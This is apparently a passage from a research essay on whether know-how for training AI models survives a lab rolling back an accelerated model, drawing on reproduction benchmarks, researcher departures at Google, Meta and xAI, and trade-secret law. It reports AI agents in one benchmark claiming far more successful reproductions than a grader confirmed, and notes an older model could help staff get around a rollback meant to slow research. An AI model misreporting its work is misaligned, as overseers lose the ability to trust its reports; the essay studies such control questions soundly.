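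In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 describes the scale of one such project, Tülu 3. It was a post-training project, in which the team took a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and trained it further to make it more useful. More than 20 people worked on it from mid-July to late November 2024. They evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from experiments. At least 80 percent of the experiments were on the smallest model, where a run took less than a day, and only a handful were on the largest.

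Lambert thinks two to four engineers could now apply the same approach. As a general rule, he says, doing something new takes ten times the resources of repeating work that others have documented thoroughly. The documents are public, so these engineers, unlike Paino's five to ten people, would not need to work for the company that made the original. This is still a practitioner's estimate, and it concerns post-training, which is cheaper than training a model from scratch and in which mistakes do less harm. Teams can improve post-training continuously, whereas a laboratory may do only a few big pretraining runs a year and has to fit its improvements into those.

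A thorough record mostly saves readers from repeating the hundreds of experiments that did not work, and is less help in choosing the next one. Lambert says that managing "yolo runs", large runs in which a team gambles on several untested changes at once, is a coveted skill, and that people who have it keep it to themselves. He also warns labs against letting information collect in separate groups, but admits that this is to some extent inevitable when the best employees hold so much of the know-how.

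By late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap in performance doesn't show how much know-how is still confined to a few people in a few companies. A company can narrow the gap by training on a stronger model's output (a method known as distillation) without learning how the stronger model was made, and downloading a model's weights doesn't teach anyone how to train the next one. The gap in know-how could therefore be much larger than the gap in performance, or there could be none if the laboratories that are behind are mainly short of chips.

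### Know-how that goes out of date

An engineer can remember everything about how to train a model and still become less useful. The rule Meta's team found for choosing a checkpoint depends on a scaling factor, which the program needed only because of its number format. Many later runs have used a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which can represent much smaller values and usually needs no scaling factor. Someone who learned to read the factor in 2021 may still remember how, but can't use that skill on runs without one.

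Knowledge of hardware goes out of date in the same way. According to Deciphr AI, the OpenAI team said that a new generation of machines fails often early in a run, and that failures drop considerably once people understand the causes. The company then buys a newer generation, and the engineers have to learn its faults. Software has to change as well. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the system it had used for GPT-4, because no single computer cluster was big enough and they had to spread the run over several.

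Some of what the engineers knew would have survived these changes. Trying an idea on a small model first is sensible on any hardware, and so is tracking down a crash that happens once in a thousand steps. Knowledge of particular faults and their workarounds seems to go out of date fastest. Much of a logbook is knowledge of this kind, and a record of OPT's bad machines is now mainly of historical interest.

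In the factory model, this kind of loss would be hard to tell from forgetting, as it was when Lockheed changed the TriStar. Lambert makes a similar distinction in the Interconnects article. He thinks the team would have finished Tülu 3 about a month sooner, saving nearly a quarter of the project's time, if it had been working on the same thing all year. But he says little of the effort went into relearning what the team used to know, and more went into absorbing what other people had produced in the meantime.

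Losing outdated know-how often does no harm. Meta did not need to know how to keep a training run going on OpenAI's older chips, and it made its model for about an eighth of the price. If one laboratory stops for two years while others continue, it may find its old model easier to make when it resumes, because the others will have improved the public tools. This would not happen if the whole field had stopped.

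A rollback alone can make some know-how useless. Staff who have spent six months with a newer model learn what it is good at, how to set it a task and which mistakes to look for. When the laboratory withdraws the model, they still know all this but can no longer use it. If they then work more slowly, a manager might conclude that they have forgotten how to do research, or never learned. The manager could check by giving a few of them the newer model back for a week. If they worked as fast as before, that would show they had not forgotten how to use it, but not whether they could work well without it.

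## Machine-learning papers: what they leave out and what AI agents can recover

After a rollback, the staff still have an older model, which may be able to work out some of what they have forgotten. The closest evidence comes from attempts to use AI agents to rebuild programs from published machine-learning papers. A reader of such a paper learns the main idea and the reported scores, but has to guess many smaller choices, such as how the authors cleaned their data. An engineer who half remembers a method from an accelerated run would be in a similar position.

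Authors often omit even basic facts. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference for a test of AI agents. They needed to know how much computing each main result required, but could take the figure directly from only 20 of the papers. For seven papers, the files their authors had released gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

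### Three ways to fill the gaps

In March 2026 Li and colleagues described PaperRepro, a system that tries to recover these missing choices. They count a choice as tacit knowledge if an agent cannot settle it from the paper alone but can with richer resources. They add the resources in three steps and match each step to one of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

| What the agent gets | What Li and colleagues call the knowledge it recovers |
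|---|---|
| Papers that the target paper cites, with their code | Relational |
| Feedback from running its own program | Somatic |
| Code and feedback from many similar papers | Collective |

A language model first ranks the cited papers by how useful their code is likely to be, and the system keeps the best few. For each component of the new program, the agent then decides whether to reuse existing code, adapt it or write something new. It wrote only 28 percent of the code from scratch for papers on recommendation systems and 23 percent for papers on time series. Apparently, much of what the authors left out was knowledge they expected readers to have from earlier work.

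Next, the agent runs the program and reads the error messages, logs and scores. It compares the scores with the published ones, changes the code and tries again until the results are close enough or it runs out of attempts.

For the third step, the system practises in advance on 191 other papers. It groups those with similar methods, tries to reproduce each paper, and notes choices that recur in about half or more of a group. It keeps a note only if the note improves results on a separate set of 30 papers. On one task, the notes from the first round were simple engineering rules, and by the third round they included advice on how to design the method itself.

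Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers covering ten tasks in three fields: recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (which deals with networks of connected items). They measured how far the agent's program was from the authors' official one:

gap = |official score − agent's score| / the larger of the two

A program that does not run has a gap of 100 percent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent, compared with 34.72 percent for AutoReproduce, the best earlier system, and about 66 percent for OpenHands, a general coding agent. All three used Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement came from how PaperRepro organised the work. Its gap was 3 percent on long-term forecasting but 25 percent on detecting anomalies.

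A program can reach the right score by the wrong method, so experts also read the code. Their average rating for faithfulness and completeness was 8.5 out of 10 for PaperRepro and 6.2 for AutoReproduce.

To see what each part contributed, Li and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the test in two of the three fields.

| Part removed | Gap, recommendation systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
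| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Deciding what cited code to reuse or adapt | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Patterns from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

These increases overlap, so they cannot be added up to work out each part's share. Feedback mattered most, but some of its effect may come from ordinary debugging. Without feedback the agent cannot repair a program that crashes, and every crash counts as a gap of 100 percent.

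### What this definition cannot measure

Under this definition, a choice counts as tacit knowledge only if the agent can settle it once it has all the resources, including code and feedback. PaperRepro's success therefore can't show how much know-how stays tacit in Collins's stronger sense, where nobody can foresee how to make it explicit. The remaining 10 percent gap does not measure this either, because it could also come from the agent's mistakes or chance differences between runs.

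Li and colleagues also needed the official code to calculate the gap, so for every paper they tested, somebody had already written the missing choices into a program. Like the short wire in Collins's laser, this was explicit knowledge that the paper lacked. Even the "collective" patterns ended up as written notes, which improved other models' results by about 9 to 13 percent on average when the researchers copied them over. Such notes record what a community has usually done, but they are less likely to capture its sense of when an odd result is acceptable, which was Collins's point about the baker.

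The definition also depends on which agent reads the paper. A more capable agent could settle more choices from the paper alone, so the same paper would involve less tacit knowledge for that agent. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what the authors know, but it suits the rollback question of what a particular team could rebuild with a particular model.

PaperRepro also had the scores it was supposed to reach, which was an important advantage. The Fogbank team similarly had old samples to match. If a laboratory withdrew its results, its agents would lose this advantage only if the staff had also forgotten the numbers, and a single striking number is easy to remember.

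### How often agents succeed

Broader tests have given less encouraging results. In the best-known, PaperBench (2025), agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, and a grader marks their work against detailed criteria the authors helped write. Several research groups have since built harder or larger versions.

Salunkhe and colleagues sorted their 100 papers by what the authors had released. When code, data and trained weights were all available, the best agent reproduced the main result of 41 percent of the papers. The best rate was 27 percent without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15 percent without the code. The researchers did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 would probably do better.

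People have done much better than agents without the authors' code, at least on older papers. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that one researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162, or 64 percent. That is about four times the agents' rate, but the papers and the standard of success were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The result still suggests that an experienced reader can often supply what authors leave out.

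In 63 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues graded, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually checked it before using much compute on it. Agents also misjudged their own work. They claimed 128 successes, while the grader confirmed 73, some of which the agents had not claimed. An engineer who asked an older model to rebuild a lost method would still need to judge whether it had succeeded.

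More capable agents have the same weakness. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of the latest agent set-ups on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59 percent of the available marks but fully reproduced only 14 percent of the results, and for 71 of the tasks, none of the ten fully reproduced the results. The agents often built plausible models and ran them, but were worst at validating the results. In *PRBench* (2026), an earlier test on physics papers, agents were also better at understanding methods than at getting accurate numbers, and the best overall score was 34 percent.

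After a rollback, staff would work with AI agents, as participants did in a 19-day event to reproduce papers from the 2026 ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found that at least one claim was verified in 51 percent of the papers and that 266 papers, about 12 percent, were fully reproduced. For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results. Participants had little time for each paper, so these rates are probably well below what a team could achieve by concentrating on one method it badly wanted to recover.

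Agents can also learn to replicate research better. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to redo experiments from published papers. Faraday plans the work and uses a coding agent that runs on GPT-5.5, a much larger model. On papers from fields outside its training, it scored 8 percent higher on average than GPT-5.5 working alone and 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the skill of filling gaps is therefore general, and engineers can store it in a model separate from the one that writes the code. A laboratory that rolled back its main model might still have a system like Faraday.

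### Learning from what experts do

A laboratory also has records of what its people did, such as their code changes and the experiments they stopped. Polanyi would expect experts to explain these choices only partly. A language model might be able to infer some of what they leave out by studying the choices themselves.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead took 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply, and asked GPT-4o to write down how the experts were thinking. They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics one of the two guides.

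Without a guide, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. With the guide from the interviews, the difference was 0.43, and with GPT-4o's guide, the novices scored about the same as the experts. GPT-4o scored the replies, but its ratings agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors.

Most of the gain was in tone. Under the model's guide, tutors were to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies opened with something like "Good try". Novices who used it did not write significantly more useful replies than those who used the experts' own guide. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and general teaching tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the guide drawn from the experts, though the replies were less useful. The experts' own guide, which came from interviews, did mention encouraging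 and motivating the child, but only among the ten options listed under each of two steps. The experts had therefore put this part of their skill into words, but it was less prominent in their guide than in GPT-4o's.

When Cho and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, its guides were no better than having no guide.

Choosing what research to do relies on a sense of quality that is harder to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of such a sense people could express. They built three predictors for each of 42 kinds of real decision, including which papers a conference accepted and which short stories readers liked. The first used only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether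 a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and a language model judged how well each text met them. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and the decisions.

They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a successful text above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that people can put into words is then

share = (score with written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the trained model − 0.5)

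For readers' votes on short stories, the scores were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 57 percent. In academic peer review, the share was 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. When the second and third predictors disagreed about which paper would be cited more, the trained model was correct roughly four times as often.

Adding more criteria, wording them better and using stronger judges did not close the gap. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that tacit knowledge explains the remaining gap, although it tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, as Collins's idea of collective knowledge would suggest. A model can at least learn from past decisions something that nobody has managed to write as a rule. A laboratory that recorded which experiments its researchers approved could train a model to imitate their taste after they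 left. But the model would learn what they liked, including any mistakes they shared, and a paper that reviewers like may still be wrong.

### Why a frontier training run is harder to recover

The published experiments in these tests are much smaller than a frontier training run. Salunkhe and colleagues left out any experiment that needed more than 96 hours on a single H100 AI chip, and Faraday had an hour on a seventh of a chip. Meta's run for OPT-175B took roughly 800,000 chip-hours, assuming the job was running a little over half the time. Even allowing for its slower chips, that run was thousands of times larger than anything in either test.

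The size of an experiment matters because feedback was the most valuable part of PaperRepro. An agent that can run a small experiment dozens of times in a day can recover a forgotten setting by trial and error, even if it has no feel for the right answer, but a laboratory may do only a few of its largest runs in a year. Engineers can try most ideas on small models first, as the Tülu 3 team did, but Meta's engineers were still changing important settings in the middle of their final run.

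The papers in RECLAIM that needed the most computing were also the hardest for agents, which succeeded in only one of 48 attempts. The agents used just 6 percent of the computing they were allowed, so the limit did not stop them. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are more complicated, since more of them require a full training run. The result is weak evidence about what a leading laboratory's agents could do, because it covers only twelve papers and the agents were not the best available.

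Leading companies also publish little of the code that PaperRepro would look for in its first step. A laboratory's own older code and logs could substitute for that published code, and rollback alone would not remove them.

### What staff can afford to forget

Suppose that during an accelerated run, the agents found a way of mixing training data that cut the cost of a model by a fifth. Six months after the rollback, the engineers remember the general idea and the size of the saving, but none of the settings. An older model that is good at reproducing papers could start from what they remember and test hundreds of mixtures on small models until it found one that saved about as much, so the engineers would have lost very little by forgetting the settings.

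If nobody on the staff had noticed the new method, the older model would have no description to work from and would have to rediscover it. It would also have trouble with a method whose benefit appears only in a full-sized run, where each wrong guess could waste weeks. Engineers who had managed such runs would be harder to replace than those who remembered many settings.

The amount the older model could recover depends on its capability, as the failure of Claude 3 Haiku shows. A laboratory that rolls back by a few months would normally return to a model nearly as capable as the one it withdrew. Forgetting would then set the research back less, but if the laboratory withdrew the records to slow the research down, the same model would help its staff get around the restriction.

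## Google, Meta and xAI: what happens when researchers leave

If the know-how for training a frontier model is mostly in the heads of people who have done it, a laboratory that loses several of them at once should do noticeably worse. Google, Meta and xAI have all lost or replaced senior researchers since 2025 while keeping their code, records and computers. The rankings of their later models are some evidence of how much the laboratories depended on the people who left.

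### Who left Google

Early in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of combined benchmark results, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google promised a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but missed that date and another in July.

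In mid-June, Noam Shazeer, who had joined Google in 2000 and helped lead the Gemini project, announced that he was going to OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Within a day, Google also lost John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On 5 August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found a company called Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had also helped lead Gemini, so the project lost three leaders in seven weeks. The same day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, handed daily control of the laboratory to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

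Many less famous people were leaving too. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two.

DeepMind was therefore still growing, and its number of specialists in language models and related systems would have grown too. These specialists made up 19.2 percent of the past year's leavers and 15.6 percent of its recruits, but at two recruits for each leaver, DeepMind would have hired about 31 of them for every 19 it lost. Zeki describes a net loss of this expertise on the basis of the two percentages. If DeepMind did lose know-how, the reason would be that the newcomers had less experience or had not worked together.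 Zeki's figures also exclude managers and executives, so they may miss some of the most experienced leavers.

### What observers expected and what happened

Two days after Dean left, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google's chances of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They work for SemiAnalysis, whose research many AI investors read. They expected Meta and xAI to overtake Google by the end of the year. Techzine's *Google departures spell trouble for Gemini* also expressed doubt that Gemini had a future at the frontier.

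eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini*, however, found no measurable slowdown after the June departures. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the August changes meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day.

Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The table shows where its best model stood on the Artificial Analysis index during the year.

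| 2026 | Google's best model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | First |
| Early August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Eighth or ninth |
| Early September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Sixth, on a revised index |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

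The August position comes from Kan and colleagues, and the September one from Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Positions are safer to compare than scores because Artificial Analysis changes the tests as well as the list of models, as Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 when it led the index, but the same model scored only 30 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published about seven months later.

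Carbon scored 59 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), just one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, and only selected users could try it at first. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that Neon did slightly better, but OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models by then.

Google did better on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Carbon, Argon and Neon took the first three places, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure users' preferences, which don't always match a model's abilities. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested Neon on their own set of tasks and called it an impressive improvement but still overrated. Even so, one firm had put Google's chances at zero in August,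 and less than twelve weeks later Google took first place on a leading index.

### Why Google recovered

Gemini 4 is a poor test of whether Google could manage without Dean and Vinyals, because they were still there when its training began. Lundy reports in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that Google said in July the model was already in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Shazeer had left by then but may well have helped to plan it. The remaining staff had to finish the run and turn the result into a product, which takes skill, but people who have since left might have made the hardest choices. The first generation of Gemini that Google plans entirely after August 2026 will be a better test.

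The same person was also still in charge of the work. Cai (2026) reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before August, while Hassabis had stopped managing Gemini soon after starting it in 2023. So the famous people who left were not necessarily the ones the training run depended on most.

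Google's slump had begun before most of these departures, and it probably helped to cause them. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites staff who said people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind. They were also tempted by shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had yet to go public. Three engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on Google's failure, starting in the summer of 2025, to give coding enough priority. By August coding had become a "big focus", and in October Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. On this account, Google had the know-how all along but had been applying it to other things.

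Computing power is harder to assess. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) put Google's planned spending for the year at $190 billion, which few other companies could match. But Cai's sources said a chip shortage had held Gemini back, and Kan and colleagues thought Google was making the shortage worse by selling chips to rivals. They estimated that more than a fifth of Google's chip shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic. Google has not published how much computing power Gemini 4 used, so outsiders can't tell whether the team got more after August.

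AI tools may have made up for some of the lost labour. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had pressed the company to put resources into AI that could improve itself. The rankings don't show how much Google gained from this, but Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, reports that agents at OpenAI did the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Researchers who leave a laboratory lose access to its unreleased models.

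Gemini's ranking also doesn't show what Google lost when Jumper left, because a language benchmark doesn't measure skill in protein research. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind, and the laboratory had moved most of the original team to other projects in the year before July. If that team had a shared sense of which protein results to trust, it may well be gone.

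### Meta replaces its Llama team

Meta deliberately broke up its own team. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers who had used earlier versions. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Meta filled the division's central group largely with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025, it cut about 600 AI jobs but spared that group.

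Before this, Meta seemed to have everything except a team that worked well. Nathan Lambert had written in Interconnects that it was still looking for a culture that would make full use of its "wonderful talent and resources". Lambert (2026), in *RSI's human factors*, says the old Llama organisation was known for political infighting and that Meta was right to "torch" it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

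The new laboratory's models are called Muse. In early September 2026, a little over a year after the reorganisation, Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index, though Google was then at its lowest point. A later model, Muse Wonder, was third on Arena until Neon overtook it in November. Meta did less well on the wider set of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its revised index on 27 October, no Meta model was in the top six. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google had the sixth.

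Meta became competitive again about a year after replacing much of its team, which suggests that the old team's particular know-how was not essential. However, Meta did not have to work everything out again, because it could hire people who had just been training its rivals' best models. It was still doing so in 2026, when 21 percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Meta. It also had many chips and all of Llama's code. The new structure may have helped, as Lambert thinks, but Meta changed its people and structure at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

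### Turnover at xAI

Elon Musk and eleven others founded xAI in 2023. Among the founders, Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025 and Igor Babuschkin left that August. By February 2026, about half of the twelve had gone. Other staff were leaving too. In a court document from October 2025, OpenAI called the exodus "widespread" and listed xAI's top lawyer and one of its top engineers among the recent losses. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit from xAI, so it had an incentive to make xAI look weak.

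xAI went on producing good models for some time. In August 2026, with at least half of its founders gone, it was still ahead of Google on the Artificial Analysis index. In late October its Grok 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work, though no xAI model was among the top six on the revised index.

Lambert treats xAI as a warning that "one too many batches of talent turnover without a plan" can stifle an organisation. The rankings fit this view, but they would look much the same if xAI had improved more slowly than Google for some other reason. A company can fall in the rankings without losing any know-how, because its rank also depends on how fast its rivals improve. If the people who leave strengthen a rival, the company will fall further behind even if it can still do everything it used to do.

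### Stars or organisations

Lambert thinks an organisation can matter more than its best individuals. Google recovered after losing several of the industry's most admired engineers, Meta improved after rebuilding its organisation, and Chinese laboratories keep up with far fewer resources, perhaps because they are better organised. He expects Anthropic's stable structure to contribute more to its success than early access to its next model. He values something close to Sims's transactional knowledge, which is knowing how to work with other groups.

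Lambert published this in December 2026, after the Gemini 4 results were known. He admits he had "flirted" with the idea that Google was doomed. His explanation could also fit almost any result, because he could call a successful upheaval a necessary reform and a failed one turnover without a plan.

Google's recovery supports Lambert's view less than it first appears to, because Kan and colleagues also blamed the organisation. They attributed Google's trouble to its slow, timid and bureaucratic culture, not to Dean or Shazeer, so they did not expect new leaders to fix it. Their prediction was wrong even though they agreed with Lambert about what mattered. Perhaps the culture was better than they thought, or improved quickly under new leaders. Lambert suspects that the article itself helped by giving the Gemini team a strong reason to prove them wrong.

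The opposing view is that a few people know things that nobody else can easily learn. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reprints part of a June 2025 Wall Street Journal article about Zuckerberg's recruiting. In it, a researcher says the leading experts have "tribal knowledge", which, according to the article, is almost impossible to replicate. Zuckerberg had failed to hire two of the biggest names, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its research chief, Mark Chen.

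According to the same article, researchers from rival companies had lived together in group houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. If so, this fits Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a community, although here the community would extend across several competing laboratories. That would help explain why Google and Meta could both lose important people and remain competitive, since each could hire others who had learned in the same circle.

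### What the pay shows

Companies act as if individuals matter. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In 2024 Google spent more than $2 billion, or $2.7 billion by other accounts, to license technology from Character.AI and bring back Shazeer and part of his team. He left again less than two years later. The price covered more than Shazeer's knowledge, and Google presumably got a lot for its money, because he helped lead Gemini before leaving and his colleagues could learn from him.

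A replaceable researcher can still be worth an enormous salary. Suppose a tenth of Google's $190 billion, or $19 billion, goes towards Gemini. Someone whose judgement saves 1 percent of that by stopping bad experiments early is worth $190 million a year. Google could sensibly pay a large part of that sum even if other people would have spotted the same mistakes a few months later, because a few months are valuable in a close race.

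Companies also pay researchers for reasons other than their know-how. A famous recruit attracts others, reassures investors and is no longer available to a rival. Cottier estimated that about $8 million could replace most of the skill of a leading laboratory's staff for a team copying GPT-3, a model that already existed. The very large offers are for people who might make the next model better than anyone else's. The offers are therefore good evidence of what being ahead is worth, but they are poor evidence that a laboratory would lose the ability to train its existing models if these people left.

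### What a departing researcher may take

In the United States, people who change jobs may use their general skill and experience but may not take trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The settings for an unreleased model could be a trade secret, while a sense of when a loss curve looks wrong is more like a skill.

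Memorising a trade secret does not make it legal to use. Courts in several American states have treated memorised customer lists much like copied ones. But a company that sues has to identify the secret it says it has lost, and it can't do that for knowledge nobody has put into words. Trade-secret law therefore mainly protects explicit knowledge and the part of relational knowledge that someone could write down if asked.

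xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove even that much. xAI sued in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its staff to get source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for it at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

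xAI tried again with a narrower claim about a senior engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said OpenAI wanted to learn about reinforcement learning and other post-training methods that Li understood from his work on Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and did not allow another. As Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, she held that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that this did not show OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Li never worked for OpenAI. xAI is suing him separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

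The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler said that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one." In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, she explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that even downloaded files would not be enough on their own. Had the case continued, xAI would have faced what Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls the black box problem: it is hard to show from a finished model's weights that its makers used a particular stolen method.

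Some employers try to delay the transfer instead, with noncompete agreements that make people wait before joining a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids these agreements for almost all employees. British courts will enforce them if they are reasonable. Former DeepMind staff said in 2025 that some contracts in London barred people from joining competitors for six months or a year while Google went on paying them.

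A year's wait probably makes a researcher's knowledge of particular settings and faults less useful, but has less effect on their judgement about which experiments to try. The wait also only delays the move. A judge can order a former employee to return a laptop and delete files, but not to give up a skill. A laboratory that wanted its staff to unlearn something would face the same limit, and those staff could still take what they had learned to a competitor.

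### One company's loss and a whole field's

Departures are better evidence that people were replaceable than that they were essential. If a laboratory does well after someone leaves, it evidently did not need that person for the work it did next. If it does badly, the cause may be lost know-how, but it may also be low morale, a shortage of chips or the problems that made people leave. Google's result is consistent with the estimate that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, since a laboratory with thousands of technical staff can lose many of them and still have enough for a job of that kind.

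All three companies lost people while the rest of the field kept working. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, where most of them presumably kept using the same skills. DeepMind could recruit replacements from those rivals, read new papers and learn from competing products what was possible. None of this would be available after a general halt. The skills would fade everywhere at once, and a laboratory restarting work would have no competitor to hire from. The makers of Fogbank were closer to that position, because nobody else had been making it.

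The time is also far too short. Google released Gemini 4 Neon only fifteen weeks after Dean left, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a span of two generations.

Google's experience is more relevant to a rollback, in which one laboratory loses an important contributor and everyone else carries on. But when Dean and Vinyals left, the person who took full control had already been overseeing the work for more than a year. After an accelerated run, the withdrawn model might have been making most of the decisions, so the staff replacing it would have had much less recent practice.

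## Research done by teams of AI agents: what the people in charge came to know

No laboratory is known to have completed a full accelerated run and then rolled back the model. The closest recorded cases are three projects from the second half of 2026, in which AI did most of the research and people set the goal or checked the result.

All three are mathematics projects, not training runs. A computer can check a proof step by step, so the people in charge can be sure it is right without understanding it. Nobody can check in the same way whether a change to a training run will help at full scale. A proof also fails if one step is missing, whereas a training run that lacks one of its improvements still works but costs somewhat more.

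### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is an integer greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians have long wanted a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, but writing one is slow because the proof must include steps a human author would skip. A project at Imperial College London has funding from 2024 to 2029 for a first phase, which will still assume some older results without proof.

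Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running an unreleased Claude model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher directing the work, occasionally set priorities for the agents, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

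The team's most important decision was how the agents should work together. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with three colleagues (DAPLab, 2026). It links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on, so any agent can see what is ready to prove. The team had this know-how before the run and kept it afterwards, and the main idea can be explained in a sentence.

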